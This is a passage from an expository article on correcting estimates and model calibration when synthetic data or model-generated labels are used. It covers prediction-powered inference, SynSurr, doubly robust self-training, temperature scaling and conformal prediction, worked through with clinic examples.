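
The clinic's weight depends on knowing that the generator's mean is typically off by 2. In practice, this is usually a guess. If the clinic puts 0.2 on the generator and reports a standard error of 0.89, a wrong guess has these effects:

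| Generator's true typical error | True standard error | Nominal 95% intervals that contain the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.13 | 88% |
| 8 | 1.79 | 67% |

The synthetic data improve the estimate as long as the typical error is below 3, so the method still helps with a moderately bad guess. Comparing the generator's mean with the clinic's own gives only one observation of the error, and that observation includes the clinic's sampling error. Comparisons at several other clinics would be more informative, and real labels can also correct the error directly.

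A harder problem is that a generator may be good at estimating one quantity and bad at estimating another, so no single weight is right for both. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the generator's rate for it is typically off by half that. Its 10,000 records are then worth about 2,900 real patients for estimating the disease rate, but only 25 for estimating the mean reading.

If the developer uses the weight for the mean, the model can learn that the disease is much rarer than it is. The clinic's 100 real patients probably include nobody who has it. About 10 of the 10,000 synthetic patients do, but at a weight of 0.0025 each, they count as 0.025 of a patient out of a weighted total of 125. That is one in 5,000, a fifth of the true rate. Separate weights for important groups would avoid this, if the developer knows which groups those are and how well the generator represents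 them.

### Extra rare cases

Some developers do the opposite and generate more rare cases than exist in reality, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe several ways to do this. SMOTE, an older method, creates new cases by interpolating between similar real ones. CTGAN can generate records for a chosen category, and it samples rare categories more often during training. A newer method, CoDSA, directs a generator such as a diffusion model towards parts of the data with few real records.

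Adding synthetic records of only one outcome changes the base rate and therefore every predicted probability. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the developer adds 980 synthetic patients who have it. Sick and healthy patients are now equally common, and the odds of disease are 99 times too high. If a patient's symptoms justify a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, the model will predict odds of 11 to 1, or a probability of 0.92.

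The developer can undo this by dividing the model's predicted odds by 99, or by giving every sick patient a weight of 1/99 in training. Either correction works only if the synthetic patients have the same range of symptoms as real ones. Interpolated patients tend to be too alike because they always lie between existing ones. A model trained on them may therefore be too sure that a patient with unusual symptoms is healthy. Adding 980 synthetic patients also doesn't justify narrower error bars if they all derive from the same 10 real ones.

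Both corrections also require knowing how many cases the developer added. Without a label, someone who receives the finished table sees 1,980 patients and can reasonably conclude that half of them are sick.

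## Using real data to correct and recalibrate

The weight for a synthetic record depended on a guess about how wrong the generator usually is. A clinic with even a hundred real labels can instead measure the error and subtract it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of its 10,100 real patients have an infection, but its laboratory has tested only 100 of them, chosen at random. A model uses the clinic's records to label each patient infected or not. It labels 30% of the 10,000 untested patients infected, and 30 of the 100 tested patients. The laboratory found only 25 infections among those 100. The model had labeled 7 uninfected patients infected and missed 2 real cases, so its estimate for the tested patients is 5 percentage points too high.

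The correction that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose is to take the average prediction for the untested patients and subtract the average error for the tested ones:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction, $\tilde x_j$ is an untested patient's record, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a tested patient's record and laboratory result. If the predictions are too high by $b$ on average, the first term estimates the true share plus $b$ and the second estimates $b$. The difference is right on average however bad the model is. The two terms come from different patients, so their variances add:

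$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{100}+\frac{0.46^2}{10{,}000}}\approx0.030$$

The errors have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the predictions, which are all 0 or 1, have one of 0.46.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions treated as real | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.291 to 0.309 |
| 100 laboratory results alone | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.165 to 0.335 |
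| Prediction-powered inference | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.191 to 0.309 |

The naive interval is by far the narrowest, but it does not contain 0.25. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 204 laboratory tests, so the predictions roughly double the effective sample size. Adding more untested patients would hardly help. Even with a million of them, the standard error would still be 0.030, because nearly all of it comes from having only 100 laboratory tests.

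It may seem odd that a biased model can add any information. But the untested patients are real, and only their labels are synthetic. Rearranging the formula shows what they contribute:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\bigl(\bar f_{\text{untested}}-\bar f_{\text{tested}}\bigr)$$

If the model had flagged 33 of the tested patients and its average error had been the same, the laboratory would have found 28 infections. The clinic could then tell that its random sample contained too many patients who looked infected, and would lower the estimate from 0.28 to 0.25.

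Survey statisticians have long used a similar formula, called the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and tested it on datasets where they knew all the labels but hid most of them. In every application, the naive interval missed the true value. They also counted how many real labels each valid method needed to establish a finding:

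| Question | With predictions | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are chemical modifications of proteins more common in disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Is median gene expression above a set level? | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |

The saving ranges from 15% for gene expression to 60% for proteins, which is useful but far from making real labels unnecessary.

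### Biased samples and bad predictions

The method requires the tested patients to be a random sample of the same population as the untested ones. Suppose doctors had ordered tests mainly for patients with obvious symptoms, for whom the model is right on average. The measured error would be zero, so the estimate would stay at 0.30. With the same standard error, only about 62% of nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value of 0.25.

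The model also must not have learned from the 100 laboratory results. If it had memorised them, it would make no errors on those patients, so the clinic would find nothing to correct and be left with the naive estimate. One solution is to train on half of the labelled data and measure the error on the other half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead divides the data into two or more parts and rotates their roles, so that every label is used for both training and measuring error. This gave narrower and more stable intervals than a single split.

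Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise. If the model picked 30% of patients at random and labelled them infected, its errors would have a standard deviation of 0.63. The standard error would be 0.063, almost 50% larger than with the laboratory results alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. It multiplies the bracket in the rearranged formula by a factor $\lambda$, which the analyst estimates from the data. For the random model the best $\lambda$ is 0, which leaves just the laboratory results. For the clinic's actual model it is about 0.73, and the standard error falls slightly further, to 0.027.

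### The Synthetic Surrogate method

A related method, Synthetic Surrogate or SynSurr, never uses a predicted outcome in place of a real one. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe how it works for linear regression. Suppose the clinic wants to know how blood pressure changes with age, and has measured blood pressure in only some patients:

1. A model predicts blood pressure for everyone.
2. The analyst regresses the predictions on age, using all patients, and keeps the residuals, which are the part of each prediction that age doesn't explain.
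3. The analyst regresses the measured blood pressures on age and these residuals together, using only the patients with measurements.

The residuals are uncorrelated with age, so in large samples adding them doesn't change the estimated effect of age. They explain some of the other variation in blood pressure, which makes that estimate more precise. If the predictions are worthless, the residuals' coefficient is near zero. For a simple average with no explanatory variables, the three steps give exactly the $\lambda$-weighted estimate with the best $\lambda$.

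SynSurr also makes a weaker assumption about missing labels. According to Abdel-Azim and colleagues, prediction-powered inference needs labels to be missing completely at random, whereas SynSurr allows the chance of a missing label to depend on recorded characteristics. For example, a clinic could measure blood pressure more often in older patients, as long as it didn't choose people because of their blood pressure.

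### Correcting the training loss

A model's training loss is an average too, so developers can correct it in the same way. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, start from ordinary self-training, which pools real labels with a model's own. For the clinic, pooling would give an infection rate of 0.2995, because 100 laboratory results barely affect an average over 10,100 patients. Their loss for a student with parameters $\theta$ is

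$$\frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{\text{all}}\ell_\theta(x,f(x))-\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\ell_\theta(x,f(x))+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

If the generated labels are perfect, the last two terms cancel and the student learns from all $N+n$ examples. If they are useless, the first two terms cancel with enough data and the student learns only from the real labels. For a simple average with squared error, the result is the prediction-powered estimate.

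This assumes that labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. When they don't, the developer can weight the labelled examples to match. For instance, if the clinic tested older patients twice as often as younger ones, each older patient's terms would get half the weight of a younger patient's. The method is called doubly robust because the loss is right on average if either the weights or the generated labels are correct.

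Training directly on this loss was unstable, and the minus sign is a likely reason. If the generator wrongly calls a labelled patient infected, a network trained with log loss can lower the total without limit by pushing that patient's probability of infection ever closer to zero. A correction meant to remove bias can therefore reward extreme confidence. Zhu and colleagues avoided the instability by starting with the generated labels and phasing in the correction during training.

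With a fifth of the real labels, their method was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary self-training on a set of photographs in 100 categories. The advantage mostly vanished on a smaller version of the dataset. For detecting objects around a self-driving car, the corrected loss did better with a sixteenth of the labels (a score of 12.3 against 11.6) but worse with a quarter (27.5 against 28.4). The experiments measured accuracy and detection but did not test whether the student is also better calibrated.

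### Temperature scaling

Recalibrating a finished model is much simpler. Temperature scaling applies a temperature $T$ to the model's probabilities, as a sampler does. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on real data that neither the model nor its generator has seen. The model's top answer never changes, so its accuracy stays the same.

The student that learned from labels sampled at a temperature of 0.5 gives infection A a probability of 0.94, or odds of 16 to 1, but only 80% of real patients with those symptoms have infection A. On real data the best recalibration temperature $T$ is 2, which brings the odds back to 4 to 1. A modest sample is enough because only $T$ has to be estimated. With 100 such patients, the 95% interval for $T$ runs from about 1.5 to 3.1, and with 1,000 it runs from 1.8 to 2.3.

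If the developer recalibrates on new patients from the same generator, 94% of their labels are A, so the best temperature is 1 and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The test therefore misses the error it should have caught, and a larger synthetic sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

A single temperature also can't fix errors that differ between groups. Suppose a confidence of 0.94 is correct for a second, equally large group of patients. Across both groups the model is right 87% of the time, so temperature scaling changes every 0.94 to 0.87. The ECE is then zero, but the model is still overconfident by 0.07 in the first group and is now underconfident by 0.07 in the second.

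### Synthetic test sets

Testing accuracy on synthetic data has the same weakness. In the earlier comparison, classifiers scored 0.841 on their own generator's data and 0.738 on real data, but the gap varied widely between datasets. For one artificial problem, van Breugel and colleagues found a score of 0.82 on the generator's data and 0.51 on the original data, where guessing would give 0.50. For Covid-19 records, the synthetic score was too low, at 0.83 compared with 0.91 on real patients.

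They also varied the number of layers in a CTGAN trained on prostate cancer records. Classifiers trained on its output did about equally well on real patients regardless of the number of layers. When tested on synthetic data, however, classifiers trained on output from the deeper generators scored much higher, probably because those generators had overfitted and produced the same learnable patterns in both the training and test data.

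### Conformal prediction with few real cases

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one, say, 95% of the time, instead of adjusting probabilities. The developer scores real labelled cases by how badly the model predicted them, for example with 1 minus the probability it gave the true label. With 99 cases and a 95% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The prediction set for a new patient contains every diagnosis that would score at or below the threshold.

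If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls within the threshold at least 95% of the time. This holds however badly calibrated the model is, although a bad model gives larger sets. In general, with $m$ real cases and no tied scores, the chance that the set contains the right answer is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(m+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.

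With 15 real cases and a 95% target, the rule requires the 16th smallest score, but there are only 15 scores, so the set has to include every possible answer. A useful set needs at least 19 cases. Simeone and Romano give the typical number of cases as 10 to 100 divided by the permitted error rate, which is 200 to 2,000 cases at the 5% rate here.

Synthetic cases could supplement scarce real ones, but the guarantee no longer holds if they are treated as real. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* with AI-generated pictures of Siberian huskies. The pictures looked realistic, but the resulting prediction sets contained the right answer for only 60% of real huskies, against a target of 95%.

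*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic scores to set the threshold, but only within a range fixed by the real scores. In the main experiment, with 15 real and 1,000 synthetic images, the final threshold is the larger of the synthetic threshold and the highest real score. A new image has at most a 1 in 16 chance of scoring higher than all 15 real ones, so coverage is at least 93.75% however poor the synthetic images are. The prediction sets were much smaller than those from real images alone, which contained all 30 categories.

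That guarantee holds on average over many possible samples of 15. If the synthetic threshold is too low to matter, about one sample in ten will give coverage below 86%, and the developer cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* lets the developer choose a minimum coverage in advance. Suppose the target is 95% and the developer will accept 93%. The method builds two sets of answers from the real data, one at 95% and one at 93%, and a third from the pooled real and synthetic data at 95%. It keeps the answers that are in the 95% real-data set and in at least one of the other two. The result always contains the 93% real-data set, so its coverage can't fall below 93% on average, and it is never larger than the 95% real-data set.

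Good synthetic data also make coverage more stable. For magpies, coverage of the 93% sets built from real data alone fell as low as 60% with some samples, while the combined method stayed close to 95%. In another test, the researchers used 10 real proteins and 1,000 synthetic ones to decide which parts of a predicted protein structure to trust. For one protein, the real data alone led them to reject the whole prediction. With the synthetic data added, they could accept about 14% of it. The error was about 7%, above their 5% target but below their 10% limit.

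### Missing cases and later changes

None of these corrections can reveal something that is absent from both the predictions and the real sample. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease that the model never predicts. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 tested patients has it. The average prediction and the average error are then both 0, so prediction-powered inference reports a rate of 0 with a standard error of 0. This is worse than using the predictions uncorrected, because the clinic believes it has checked them. Zero cases among 100 patients are compatible with any rate up to about 3%. The clinic would need to test about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

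Temperature scaling can't help either, since a probability of zero stays zero at any temperature. Conformal prediction sets can meet their 95% coverage target while always leaving out the disease, because so few patients have it. The developer can require 95% coverage for each disease separately, but a useful guarantee then needs at least 19 real cases of this disease, and finding them would take about 19,000 randomly chosen patients.

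Corrections also go out of date. If a new machine makes the clinic's predictions 0.10 too high instead of 0.05, subtracting last year's error leaves the estimate 0.05 too high. Simeone and Romano show that when the population changes, the guaranteed coverage of conformal prediction falls by up to twice the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. If 5% of patients are now of a kind the clinic had never seen, a 95% guarantee can drop to 85%. Giving recent cases more weight helps only if someone keeps collecting them.

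### From single estimates to large models

Prediction-powered inference works for evaluating a large language model of any size because a test score is an average. Another model can grade 10,000 answers while people check a random 100 of them, and the arithmetic is the same as for the clinic. A developer could also check calibration this way, by estimating the accuracy of all answers given with about 90% confidence, though each confidence level needs its own human checks.

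Correcting a model during training is harder. Simeone and Romano point out that the corrected loss is right on average whatever the quality of the generated labels, whereas mixing real and synthetic data without a correction leaves an error that more data can't remove. But the corrected loss is right on average only for a model chosen without looking at the labelled examples. A network that trains on the same few thousand examples many times can memorise them, and its loss on them is then a poor guide to its loss on other data.

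The correction also compares a real answer with a generated one for the same input, which is possible when a person and a model have both answered the same question. A textbook chapter that a model invented from scratch has no real counterpart, and there is no reason to think the invented inputs follow the same distribution as real ones. Much of the synthetic text in pretraining therefore falls outside the theory. Simeone and Romano list language-model reasoning among the settings that may need a new theory.

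Recalibration takes little computation even for the largest models, but it needs a probability that refers to something checkable, such as a multiple-choice answer. A long written answer may contain a dozen claims, and its token probabilities mix the model's uncertainty about the facts with its uncertainty about how to word them. Before recalibrating on such answers, the developer has to get a separate confidence for each claim and have people check a random sample of the claims against real evidence.
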